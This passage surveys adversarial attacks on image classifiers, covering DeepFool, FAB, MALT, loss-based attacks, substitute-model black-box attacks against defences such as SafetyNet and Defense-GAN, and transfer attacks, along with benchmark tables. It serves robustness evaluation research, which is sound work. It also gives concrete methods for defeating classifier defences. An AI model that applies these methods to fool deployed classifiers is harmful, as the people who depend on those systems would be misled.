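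These distances are measured in the L2 norm. For other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz, and the denominator becomes the dual norm of the gradient difference. For L∞ distances, the denominator is the L1 norm, because the attacker can change every pixel value by the full amount and the effects add up. For L1 distances, it is the largest absolute entry, because the attacker does best by putting the whole change into the most sensitive pixel value.

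The choice of norm can change which class is nearest. Suppose classes B and C both have a gap of 1. B's gradient difference is 3 in one pixel value, C's is 0.2 in each of 100 pixel values, and both are zero elsewhere. B is nearer in L2, at a distance of 0.33 compared with 0.5 for C, but C is nearer in L∞, at 0.05 compared with 0.33 for B.

### Repeating the estimate at every step

A deep network has no single set of weights for each class, but near any image its logits roughly follow their gradients there. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into an attack:

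1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Estimate d(i) for every wrong class and pick the nearest.
3. Move the image by the corresponding δ.
4. Stop if the prediction has changed, and otherwise start again from the new image.

At the end, the attack lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The gap and the gradient determine the step size, so the user does not have to set it.

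DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. In a toy case with a single input x, suppose the gap is 4 − x², so the boundary is at x = 2, and the starting point is x = 1. The gap there is 3 and its slope is −2, so the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 1.5, while the true distance is 1. DeepFool moves to x = 2.5 and stops because the classification has changed, which leaves a perturbation 50% larger than necessary.

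DeepFool still found small perturbations on the undefended networks of 2015. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation had 2.3% of the image's L2 length, compared with 2.4% for the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool took about one second per image, while the optimisation method took over 50. On four small networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in L2. That comparison is a little unfair, because FGSM isn't meant to keep L2 length small. In L∞, its perturbations were about two to three times as large.

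Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that a crude attack can mislead an evaluator. They retrained a network on adversarial examples generated with FGSM, and used both FGSM and DeepFool to measure its robustness after each pass through the data. The FGSM measurements overstated the improvement and missed an early loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, set out to fix DeepFool's tendency to go too far. At each step, their attack, FAB, linearises the boundary and finds two points on it: P(x), the nearest to the current image x, and P(x₀), the nearest to the original image x₀. It then moves to a weighted average of them:

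x′ = (1 − α) · P(x) + α · P(x₀)

The weight α pulls the search back towards the original image. It grows with the current image's distance from the boundary, up to a cap of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both points stay within the limits on pixel values, whereas DeepFool computes its step without those limits and clips afterwards. FAB also extends each step slightly past the estimated boundary.

The larger change is that FAB continues after the first success, where DeepFool stops. It moves the image a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there, so that it follows the boundary inwards. In the toy case, ignoring the small extra push, FAB goes back from 2.5 to 2.35. The gap there is about −1.52 and its slope is −4.7, so the next estimate puts the boundary at 2.03. The classifier's answer at 2.03 is still wrong, and the perturbation has shrunk from 1.5 to 1.03. Random restarts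 and a short final search along the line to the original image can shrink it further.

Because FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, one run gives robust accuracy at every limit on perturbation size, while PGD needs a new run for each limit. With 100 restarts each, FAB left an average robust accuracy of 45.47% in L∞ over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five limits, and PGD left 46.07%. In L2, FAB left 35.57% and PGD left 44.94%, partly because PGD failed badly on an MNIST model trained to withstand L∞ changes. DeepFool was much weaker than both, leaving 58.81% in L∞ and 56.10% in L2. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD left robust accuracy about one percentage point lower than FAB did in L∞ and 1.5 points lower in L2.

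A saturated loss can stop PGD but not FAB, because rescaling the logits changes the gap and the gradient difference by the same factor. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 defence whose designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 90.2%, which fell to 2.5% with rescaled logits and a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

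FAB has since become less competitive. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 18 of the best CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models from RobustBench. Robust accuracy under FAB was 0.3 to 4.7 points lower than under PGD on cross-entropy, but 0.7 to 2.2 points higher than under the full AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of its evaluation because the attack posed no threat to the models under test. It also cuts the other attacks from 100 steps to 40, and its accuracies are about half a point above the leaderboard's.

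### Using the estimate once, to choose targets

The original FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore added a version that targets one class at a time, starting with the highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted Auto-PGD in AutoAttack picks its nine targets in the same way. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but leave 90 untried on CIFAR-100 and 990 on ImageNet. The worked example with B and C shows how a nearer class could be among the untried ones.

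Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to choose the nine targets by estimated distance instead. MALT (mesoscopic almost linearity targeting) works as follows:

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits as candidates (on CIFAR-100, that means all 99).
2. For each candidate, divide the gap by the norm of the gradient difference at the original image.
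3. Sort the candidates by this ratio, nearest first.
4. Run targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss for 100 iterations against each of the nine nearest, and stop at the first success.

As printed, the lemma behind the method needs two corrections. It omits the biases, and it subtracts the scores in an order that makes the ratios negative but still takes the minimum. In the example, the ratios would be −2 for B and −0.5 for C, so the minimum would select B, the farther class. The algorithm uses full logits, which include the biases, and ranks the classes correctly if it starts from the ratio closest to zero. The lemma also assumes an L2 budget, but the experiments use L∞ budgets, for which the L1 norm would be the matching choice.

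Melamed and colleagues measure computation in forward and backward passes per image. MALT's ranking takes 100 backward passes, and its nine runs of Auto-PGD take 900 forward and 900 backward passes, for a total of 1,900. AutoAttack takes up to 9,727, including 5,000 queries for Square Attack. The saving comes from dropping AutoAttack's other attacks, since nine targeted runs with its usual targets would take only 1,800 passes. The count treats forward and backward passes as equally slow. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, MALT's advantage falls from about five times to four.

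In timed runs, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack's first attacks succeed on more of the images there.

The table gives robust accuracy for all nine networks compared, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The last column gives the difference as a number of images, out of 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet. Networks with the same name were trained differently.

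| Dataset | Network | No attack | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 72.58% | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 73.83% | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 69.15% | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 79.18% | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 |
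| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 78.20% | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L+ | 77.02% | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 76.22% | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B+ | 76.00% | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 |

These gains are tiny, and some may be noise. For CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times and compared the best result with the figure on the RobustBench leaderboard. When Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same four networks, their results differed from the leaderboard's by one to four images. On the first network in the table they got 38.79%, the same as MALT's best result. Only the gain of seven images on the fourth network is clearly larger than this variation.

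MALT's individual successes are more convincing than its totals. On two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits, which AutoAttack never targets. On Swin-L, MALT's first choice of target accounted for a larger share of its successes than the usual ranking's first choice did. Searching 1,000 candidates changed nothing on that network, so the first 100 seem to be enough. The choice of attack mattered more, since using FAB on MALT's targets left 60.64% robust accuracy, compared with 59.84% for Auto-PGD.

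The evidence therefore better supports MALT as a replacement for AutoAttack that needs less compute than as a stronger attack. That conclusion is limited to models like these, whose gradients are useful to an attacker, because MALT has no gradient-free component to fall back on.

### Improving the loss instead

Later attacks have beaten AutoAttack by similarly small margins by using better loss functions. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how cross-entropy can fail because it depends only on the probability of the true class. In one attempt on an image, PGD reduced that probability to 30.25%, but the attack failed because no other class exceeded 20.24%. Another perturbation had a lower loss because it left the true class at 34.74%, but it fooled the model by raising a wrong class to 57.45%.

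Xie and colleagues use the loss p(i) − p(y), where y is the true class and i is the most probable wrong class. Its gradient adds two familiar gradients, one that moves the input away from y, weighted by p(y), and one that moves it towards i, weighted by p(i). Their probability margin attack first bases its loss on only one of the two probabilities, then switches to the difference. On 29 leaderboard models it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 3% of AutoAttack's time. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, it beat AutoAttack on all 29 models by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

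On the four CIFAR-100 networks in the table, this combination left 38.77%, 42.63%, 39.17% and 36.85% of images correctly classified, each within four images of MALT's result. The two methods improve different parts of an attack, so an evaluator could use both.

SDM (sequential difference maximisation) splits the search into stages. It first lowers the probability of the true class, then that of the second most probable class, the third and so on, which leaves more probability for the leading wrong class. On eight adversarially trained CIFAR networks, SDM alone had a success rate 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15–20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by 0.41 points. Liu and colleagues trained these networks themselves and chose SDM's stage lengths by trial on some of them, so the gain may be smaller on other networks.

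Some claims for single attacks look too strong. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes MIFPE, a loss designed to reduce rounding errors in the gradient, and claims that recent work has outperformed AutoAttack without combining attacks. Xie and colleagues tried MIFPE with both PGD and Auto-PGD, and neither version beat AutoAttack on any of their 29 models. As far as the later papers show, MALT hasn't had a comparable outside test. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues include it in their comparisons.

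### How linear is a network at that distance?

MALT measures gradients at the original image, so its ranking is useful only if those gradients still roughly hold at the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues distinguish three scales. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Very close to an image, no unit switches on or off, so a network of these units is exactly linear. Far away, the network is highly non-linear. Adversarial examples lie in between, at what Melamed and colleagues call the mesoscopic scale, where they expect the network to be almost linear. They define this to mean that the change in the gradient between x and x + v becomes negligible relative to the gradient itself as the number of pixel values d grows, for any v much shorter than √d.

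They prove a version of this for a two-layer network with a single output. The training images must lie in a linear subspace that leaves many directions of pixel space unused. Training changes only the first layer, and the activation function must be smooth, with a slope that never falls below some positive β, which rules out ReLU.

The proof uses the fact that each gradient descent update to a unit's weights is a combination of training images, so the part of the weights at right angles to all the images keeps its random starting value. The trained network still behaves like a random one in those directions, and the contributions of its many units average out to a gradient that barely changes. Earlier work had shown that adversarial perturbations exist in the same directions.

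The theorem's setting is very different from the one in which MALT is used. MALT attacks networks that were adversarially trained, which means perturbed images were added to their training data. These images generally lie outside the subspace, so training also changes the weights that the proof requires to stay random. The theorem's network has only one output, so there are no classes to rank. The theorem also requires the perturbation's L2 length to grow more slowly than √d, but a fixed L∞ budget of ε allows a length of up to ε√d.

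The theorem's constants also make its bound weak. With 1,000 hidden units, a smoothness constant of 1, a 99% guarantee and images that occupy only a few dimensions, the theorem limits the change in the gradient to about 2.3 for a CIFAR-sized image at 8/255 and 1.6 for an ImageNet-sized one at 4/255. The gradient's guaranteed length is at most β, which is below 1 for the activation function that Melamed and colleagues suggest, so the proof doesn't exclude a complete change of gradient at these sizes.

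Melamed and colleagues took more relevant measurements on two real networks from the table, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They moved each test image to the edge of the budget in 100 small steps and recorded how far the gradient had changed, as a fraction of its original length. When they moved images in random directions, the total change was very small. When they moved images along the gradient, it changed little at each step, but the changes accumulated, and the total varied widely between images.

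The average total change was nearly the same on both datasets, although an ImageNet image has about 50 times as many pixel values. The paper takes this as support, on the grounds that the change should at least not grow with the number of values. But the paper's definition requires the change to shrink towards zero, and the comparison is a weak test of a trend because it uses two different networks with different budgets.

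They also plotted the logits along the path to an adversarial example alongside the linear prediction, and the two were close for the images shown. The logits looked less linear for a photograph on which MALT succeeded and AutoAttack failed, so the approximation may be poorest on the hard images where target selection matters most. It can still be good enough, because MALT needs only a rough order of the targets. If all the estimated distances are wrong by the same factor, the order stays the same, and a good target only has to rank among the first nine.

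### Where the estimate breaks down

If a defence rounds every pixel, the gradient differences are zero. The formula then divides a positive gap by zero, so every class appears infinitely far away and the formula cannot rank them. In networks with internal jumps, such as those with k-winners-take-all layers, the gradient is erratic and can be large at one point but not around it. The formula would then make a distant class look near. Scale invariance doesn't help in either case, because it only protects against logits that are too large or too small.

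An attacker can use a surrogate gradient in the formula, but then its size matters as well as its direction. Suppose a smooth replacement for the rounding step has twice the appropriate slope. PGD still takes the same steps in L∞, because the signs haven't changed. DeepFool halves its estimate of every distance, so it moves only half as far as it should at each step. MALT's ranking of the classes stays the same, because the error affects them all equally.

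Random defences cause difficulties for DeepFool even when it averages gradients over many draws. On models that clean the image with a randomised diffusion process, *ADBM* (2024) reports that PGD with averaged gradients was significantly stronger than DeepFool with the same averaging. This is probably because DeepFool stops just past the boundary, which moves from one run to the next on a random model. PGD can keep raising the loss after the first wrong answer, which pushes the image further past the boundary and makes it more likely to fool the next draw.

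## Can a substitute model trained on the target's own answers yield better attacks?

An attacker using BPDA has to know which part of a defence spoils the gradient and what could replace it. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute model to give the same answers as the target. The substitute is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so the attacker can run any gradient attack on it and then try the resulting images on the target.

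### Learning from labels alone

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to image classifiers that three companies hosted online. Their attacker sees only the label that the target gives each image. The attacker starts with a small set S₀ of suitable images and repeats three steps:

1. Query the target for the label O(x) of every image x in the set.
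2. Train the substitute F on these images and labels.
3. Add a shifted copy of each image to the set.

The third step, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, follows the formula

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇F(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ Sₖ }

F(x)[O(x)] is the substitute's output for the label that the target chose, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The Jacobian is the matrix of gradients of all the outputs. The formula places queries along directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly. With a positive λ, the copied image moves away from the boundary, towards images that the substitute puts in the same class with more confidence. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds helped. In one test, it raised the share of images on which substitute and target agreed from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suspected that it helped because repeated steps in one direction push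 pixels out of their valid range, rather than because of the boundary.

The training set doubles in every round, so k rounds from n starting images take n · 2ᵏ queries. Six rounds took 6,400 queries when starting from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, and 9,600 when starting from 150 MNIST test images. Capping the number of new images per round after the third reduced the queries needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

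The first target was MetaMind's digit classifier. FGSM images computed on the substitute, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, made the classifier misclassify 84.24% of the MNIST test set when the substitute had started from MNIST images, and 78.72% when it had started from the drawn digits. The substitutes were poor classifiers themselves, with 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy. Attacks using logistic regression substitutes trained with 800 queries had misclassification rates of 96.19% against Amazon's service and 88.94% against Google's. With 2,000 queries and both refinements, the rates were 95.83% for Amazon and 97.72% for Google.

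These rates include the 5% to 8% of images that the services got wrong without any attack. They also depend heavily on the budget. Against a similar classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the rate was 85.22% at a budget of 0.5 but 22.35% at 0.25.

The attack was also an early sign that a substitute can work when a defence has made the model's own gradient less useful to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST model on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images using the model's own gradient and on 38.54% using a substitute's. When they trained with a budget of 0.3, the figures were 0.91% and 1.31%. However, a single FGSM step is a weak white-box attack, and an attack on the model itself with more steps might have closed the first gap.

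### Noisy copies of the images under attack

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, gave the attacker more to learn from. Their attacker sees the target's logits but not its weights, and need not know that it has a defence at all. Stochastic substitute training (SST) begins with the very images that the attacker wants to alter. The attacker makes several copies of each, adds uniform random noise with a wider range for some copies than for others, and records the target's logits for every copy. The substitute then learns to reproduce those logits by minimising the squared error

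(1/N) · Σᵢ (1/K) · Σⱼ ( zⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) − sⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) )²

where N is the number of copies, K is the number of classes, rᵢ is the noise, and zⱼ and sⱼ are the logits of the target and the substitute for class j.

Papernot and colleagues had tried Gaussian noise as query images, but their substitutes failed to learn, probably because the noise didn't resemble real inputs. SST adds Gaussian noise to real images, and its substitute only has to be accurate near those images.

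The earlier toy defence, which rounds a pixel of 0.42 to 0.4, shows why the noise helps. If the noise stays within ±0.02, every copy rounds to 0.4 and the substitute learns that the pixel has no effect. With noise of up to ±0.1, 15% of the copies round to 0.3, 50% to 0.4 and 35% to 0.5, and the best-fitting straight line has a slope of about 1.07. BPDA with the identity function assumes a slope of 1. SST gets nearly the same value from the target's answers, without requiring any knowledge of the rounding. If the defence also inverted the pixel, the case in which the identity function gave BPDA a slope of the wrong sign, the fitted slope would be −1.07.

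The attacker can't tell in advance how much noise is enough, so SST uses several levels. Hashemi and colleagues argue that weak noise alone may produce perturbations too small to fool a robust target, while strong noise alone may make them larger than necessary. Logits matter here because most noisy copies keep their label, so labels would give little information about the slope. Rounding can hide the effect of weak noise even in probabilities.

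Once the substitute is ready, the attacker minimises c · ‖δ‖ + f(x + δ) on it, where f is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss and a larger c favours smaller perturbations. After every step, the attacker submits the current image to the target. The attacker keeps lowering c until an image fools the target, and raises c after each success that improves on the best so far. Later runs use a larger κ, which makes the wrong class lead by more on the substitute and makes the image more likely to fool the target too.

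Hashemi and colleagues tested the effect of noise on an undefended MNIST model, using 100 test images and 2,100 copies of each. SST's mean L2 perturbation was 1.57 when the copies had noise added and 3.10 when they were identical. The noisy version's perturbation was about a quarter larger than that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on the model itself, which averaged 1.25. However, the control was weak because identical copies add no information, so one substitute learned from 210,000 different inputs and the other from only 100. The same number of different queries chosen another way, such as by Jacobian steps, might have worked as well as random noise.

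### Four defences

Hashemi and colleagues then attacked four defences: thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN, both covered in the discussion of BPDA, random feature nullification (RFN), and SafetyNet. RFN sets a random half of the pixels to zero on every run. SafetyNet adds a detector that examines rounded activations inside the classifier, and it also rejects images on which the classifier is unsure. Defense-GAN served as a detector too, rejecting any image that its generator could not reproduce closely. To get past SafetyNet, the attackers trained an extra substitute on the detector's scores.

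For comparison, they ran the Jacobian-based attack and an attack that transfers perturbations from four independently trained models. The table gives success rates, with the mean L2 perturbation in brackets. For the two comparison attacks, it shows the best rate among the settings tried.

| Defence | Dataset | SST | Jacobian-based attack | Transfer from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFN | MNIST | 100% (2.13) | 47% (5.15) | 93% (6.31) |
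| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 100% (2.79) | 69% (13.12) | 39% (7.47) |
| SafetyNet | MNIST | 98% (3.37) | 0% | 17% (5.58) |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 80% (4.00) | 7% (6.25) | 18% (6.33) |

In the RFN row, an attack succeeds if the model is wrong in more than 50 of 100 runs. With a stricter threshold of 90, SST still succeeded on every image, but the mean perturbation rose to 2.96. Against thermometer encoding, SST used four substitutes with different ranges of noise. A single substitute succeeded on 96% to 99% of images, with perturbations of about 3.5.

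Defense-GAN was the hardest defence for SST to attack. Its generator maps many noisy copies to nearly the same clean image, so the logits barely change and the substitute learns little. Queries were also so slow that Hashemi and colleagues attacked only 15 images. The attack succeeded on 12, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

They then tried a simpler attack, training a substitute on noisy MNIST images with the ordinary class labels instead of Defense-GAN's answers. They used the defence only to check candidate images. This attack fooled it three times in a row on each of the 100 images, with a mean perturbation of 3.23. The target's answers were therefore useful for checking images against this defence, but not for training the substitute.

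### How strong is the attack?

SST got much more information from the target than the attacks it was compared with. In the RFN test, it got ten logits for each of 70,000 noisy images and could then check 900 candidates for every image it attacked. The Jacobian-based attack got only labels, for about 9,600 training images, and submitted one FGSM image per original. The transfer attack used no information from the target. Hashemi and colleagues didn't give the Jacobian-based attack logits or a checking loop, so it is unclear how much of SST's lead came from the noisy training.

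According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful attacks that use the target's scores can succeed after dozens of queries, while attacks that use only its labels need thousands. A query attack with access to the same logits would therefore have been a fairer black-box comparison than either of those in the table.

A success rate also means little without a fixed limit on how much the attacker may change an image, since an attacker with no limit can always succeed. Only RFN has a direct comparison at the same limit. With an L∞ limit of 0.25, SST fooled RFN on 94 of 100 images, and the Jacobian-based attack fooled it on 47.

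An evaluator who owns the model can use more than its logits, so the relevant comparison is with a white-box attack that takes the defence into account. Hashemi and colleagues didn't run one on the defended models, but a rough comparison is possible for thermometer encoding because they attacked the adversarially trained network that Athalye and colleagues had built. At about 8/255, BPDA had cut this network's accuracy from 88.59% to 30%, a success rate of roughly two thirds on correctly classified images. The L2 length of perturbations at that limit cannot exceed about 1.7. SST's perturbations averaged 2.79, even though SST was designed to keep the L2 length small and BPDA was not. This suggests that SST was clearly the weaker attack on this model. The label-only Jacobian attack succeeded on only 1% of images at 8/255.

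SST's main attraction is that it needs no analysis of the defence, or only a little if the defence includes a detector, so evaluators could run it before working out a suitable replacement for the gradient. But the evidence comes from at most 100 small images per defence, and Hashemi and colleagues had to rebuild RFN and SafetyNet because no code was available.

### When do the target's answers help?

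An attacker with more data can build a stronger attack from labels alone. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, used a defended model's answers to relabel up to all of its training data, then trained a substitute on the result. They tested nine defences with this attack and with a version that used the original labels. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

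Other attackers reuse the answers they collect during a query attack. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, calls such combinations hybrid attacks. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) retrained local models on images and labels from earlier searches. On MNIST, with a query method called NES, this raised the transfer rate on new images from 60.6% to 77.9%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the rate from 65.6% to 33.4% with NES and to 8.6% with another query method. The paper's tentative explanation is that images from one search are too alike to train a model well. SST's training images are just as alike, but SST attacks those same images, whereas *Hybrid Batch Attacks* measured transfer on images the local models had not seen.

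More recent papers try to choose better training images. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the substitute first learns from synthetic photographs, and the attacker then queries the target once for each photograph in a selected subset. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) also finds that attacks are easier when the attacker can use queries to make the substitute match the target more closely.

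The recent method most similar to SST trains a new substitute around each image. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) draw 10,000 images at random from a separate dataset, keep the 299 nearest to the image under attack, and train a small network on the target's answers to those images and the attacked image itself. They attack this network with three steps of FGSM with momentum and test the resulting images on the target. If an image fails to fool the target, they add it to the training set with the target's answer and search next in a smaller region around the failed image.

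They prove that this procedure must succeed within a fixed number of rounds if the attack on the substitute always finds an adversarial example. The substitute has to fit each failed image with a fixed margin, and its gradients are bounded, so it must also classify correctly in a small neighbourhood of that image. Once the search region has shrunk to fit inside this neighbourhood, the substitute has no adversarial example left there. That would contradict the assumption, so the procedure must have fooled the target earlier. But a classifier that gives every image the same label has no adversarial examples, so the assumption must fail for that target. The guarantee therefore can't show that a given model is vulnerable unless the assumption holds in every round.

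The shrinking also seems to contribute little in practice. Each round guarantees a reduction of only 1%. On ImageNet, the attack had about 500 queries per image, and the initial training set used 300 of them. At ten candidates per round, the remaining 200 or so allow about 20 rounds, which guarantee a total reduction of only about 18%. The attack's results probably come more from the local training and the repeated checks.

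Using labels alone, the attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet photographs against an undefended ResNet-50. Its mean L∞ perturbation was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the best of the label-only query attacks. However, 0.153 is nearly ten times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 and exceeds the paper's own search limit of 0.125. The cap of 500 queries also puts the competing attacks at a disadvantage, because they normally need thousands.

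The same experiments measure the benefit of scores more cleanly. When Chistyakova and Pautov trained the substitute on the target's probabilities instead of its labels, the mean L∞ perturbation fell by 8% to 29% across the four combinations of network and dataset. This gain is useful but much smaller than SST's lead over the Jacobian-based attack, which supports the suspicion that SST's other advantages also contributed to that lead.

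Chistyakova and Pautov tested no defended networks and no white-box attack, so they don't show whether a local substitute can still compete with an adapted attack like BPDA. On adversarially trained models, the target's answers have helped little so far. Retraining in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* raised transfer to a robust MNIST model from 3.4% to at most 5.1%. *RobustBlack* (2024) tests BASES, an attack that uses the target's answers to adjust how much weight it gives each of several existing models. It succeeded on 81.08% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 2.83% against a robust one. Robust ImageNet models have many more adversarial examples than BASES found, since AutoAttack broke about a quarter of the correctly classified images on the five in the earlier comparison with MALT.

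## When do perturbations made on one model fool another, and does augmentation help?

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a source model, without querying the target, and then tries the perturbed image on the target. The source model is trained without access to the target. The two models may have different architectures, but they are usually trained on the same public dataset.

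### Why a perturbation can fit its source too closely

Suppose the attacker moves the image by a distance ε along the gradient of the source's loss. If g is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two gradients, the target's loss rises by roughly

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

When the two models' gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the step works as well as a white-box one, but at a cos θ of 0.1 it has only a tenth of the effect. Two random directions in a space of thousands of pixel values are almost perpendicular, so transfer only works if the two models have learned something in common.

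Optimising a perturbation further on the source model can make it less likely to fool other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on seven other ordinary networks. A single FGSM step fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and the other networks on an average of 28.5%. Ten smaller steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but the others on an average of 19.6%. The extra steps had fitted the perturbation to details of the ResNet-50 that the other networks didn't share.

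Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, compare poor transfer to overfitting. Computing the perturbation is like training, and trying it on the target model is like testing. Most methods for improving transfer resemble remedies for overfitting, such as using more varied data or several models instead of one.

Another borrowed remedy is to search for an adversarial example in a flat region of the loss. If the example sits on a narrow peak of the source model's loss, it may fail on the target, whose peak may be slightly to one side. An example on a broad plateau is more likely to survive such a shift. Flatness can mean that the loss changes little within a small radius, or that its gradient stays small there. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks relying on only one of these measures can settle on a flat patch next to a sharp drop, so the attack they propose penalises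 a weighted sum of both.

### Averaging over altered copies of the image

Augmentation attacks replace the source's gradient with an average over altered copies of the image:

ḡ = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(f(Tⱼ(x′)), y)

Here f is the source model, x′ is the current image, y is its correct class, and the sum runs over m transformations T₁ to Tₘ. The formula looks like EOT, but EOT averages over the defence's own randomness, whereas here the attacker chooses the transformations and the target may not apply any. If a feature of the gradient appears in only one copy, the averaging weakens it. The best-known attacks differ in their choice of T:

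- DI (diverse inputs) shrinks or enlarges the image to a random size and pads it to a fixed one. It normally uses one copy per step, transformed with a probability of one half, so the averaging happens over the course of the attack.
- TI (translation invariance) shifts the image by a few pixels in many directions. If such a shift leaves the gradient almost unchanged, undoing the shift gives a displaced copy of the original gradient, and averaging many displaced copies amounts to blurring it. TI therefore computes one gradient and blurs it with a small grid of weights.
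- SI (scale invariance) divides all pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which gives five increasingly dark copies.
- Admix first adds a faint image from another class, at a fifth of its strength, and then makes the same five darker copies. It keeps the original label. With three added images, it needs 15 gradients per step.

A ten-step attack thus takes 10 gradients with DI or TI, 50 with SI and 150 with Admix.

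These attacks usually include momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward:

vₖ₊₁ = μ · vₖ + ḡ / ‖ḡ‖₁

Each step then follows the sign of v instead of the sign of ḡ. Dividing by the L1 norm puts all gradients on the same scale, and with the usual choice μ = 1, old gradients keep their full weight. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, momentum alone raised the ten-step attack's average success rate on the seven other networks from 19.6% to 34.3%.

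An attacker can also average over models. When Wang and colleagues used four convolutional networks as sources instead of one, the success rate against Swin, a vision transformer, rose from 28.1% to 65.3%. LGV (large geometric vicinity) makes many models from one by training the source for a few more epochs at a constant high learning rate, so that its weights keep changing, and saving copies along the way. Common settings give 40 copies, and each step of the attack uses a different one.

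### A benchmark with one set of rules

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and sorted them into six groups. Attacks in the first five groups change the gradient rule, the input, the loss, the source model or the number of source models. Those in the sixth use a trained generator to produce the perturbation. The researchers ran most single-source attacks from the same ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with ten steps and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The targets were seven other ordinary networks and five defences, including an adversarially trained network and DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model.

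The table shows the share of images that each model misclassified. All attacks from DI to Admix include momentum.

| Attack | Source | Seven other ordinary networks (average) | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 28.5% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 19.6% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| DI | 98.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% | 19.9% |
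| TI | 97.8% | 31.1% | 41.7% | 32.3% |
| SI | 100.0% | 48.5% | 40.8% | 17.7% |
| Admix | 100.0% | 61.1% | 41.8% | 20.7% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 86.7% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| DRA | 94.3% | 88.2% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 96.5% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

Augmentation helps against ordinary networks. Admix nearly doubles the average of momentum alone, and OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations, fools almost every ordinary network. TI is an exception, doing slightly worse than momentum against ordinary networks but much better against DiffPure. A ranking based only on undefended targets would not show this advantage. MEF, which searches for flat regions, is the best of the attacks that change the gradient rule. DRA retrains the source so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class, and it does best against the adversarially trained network.

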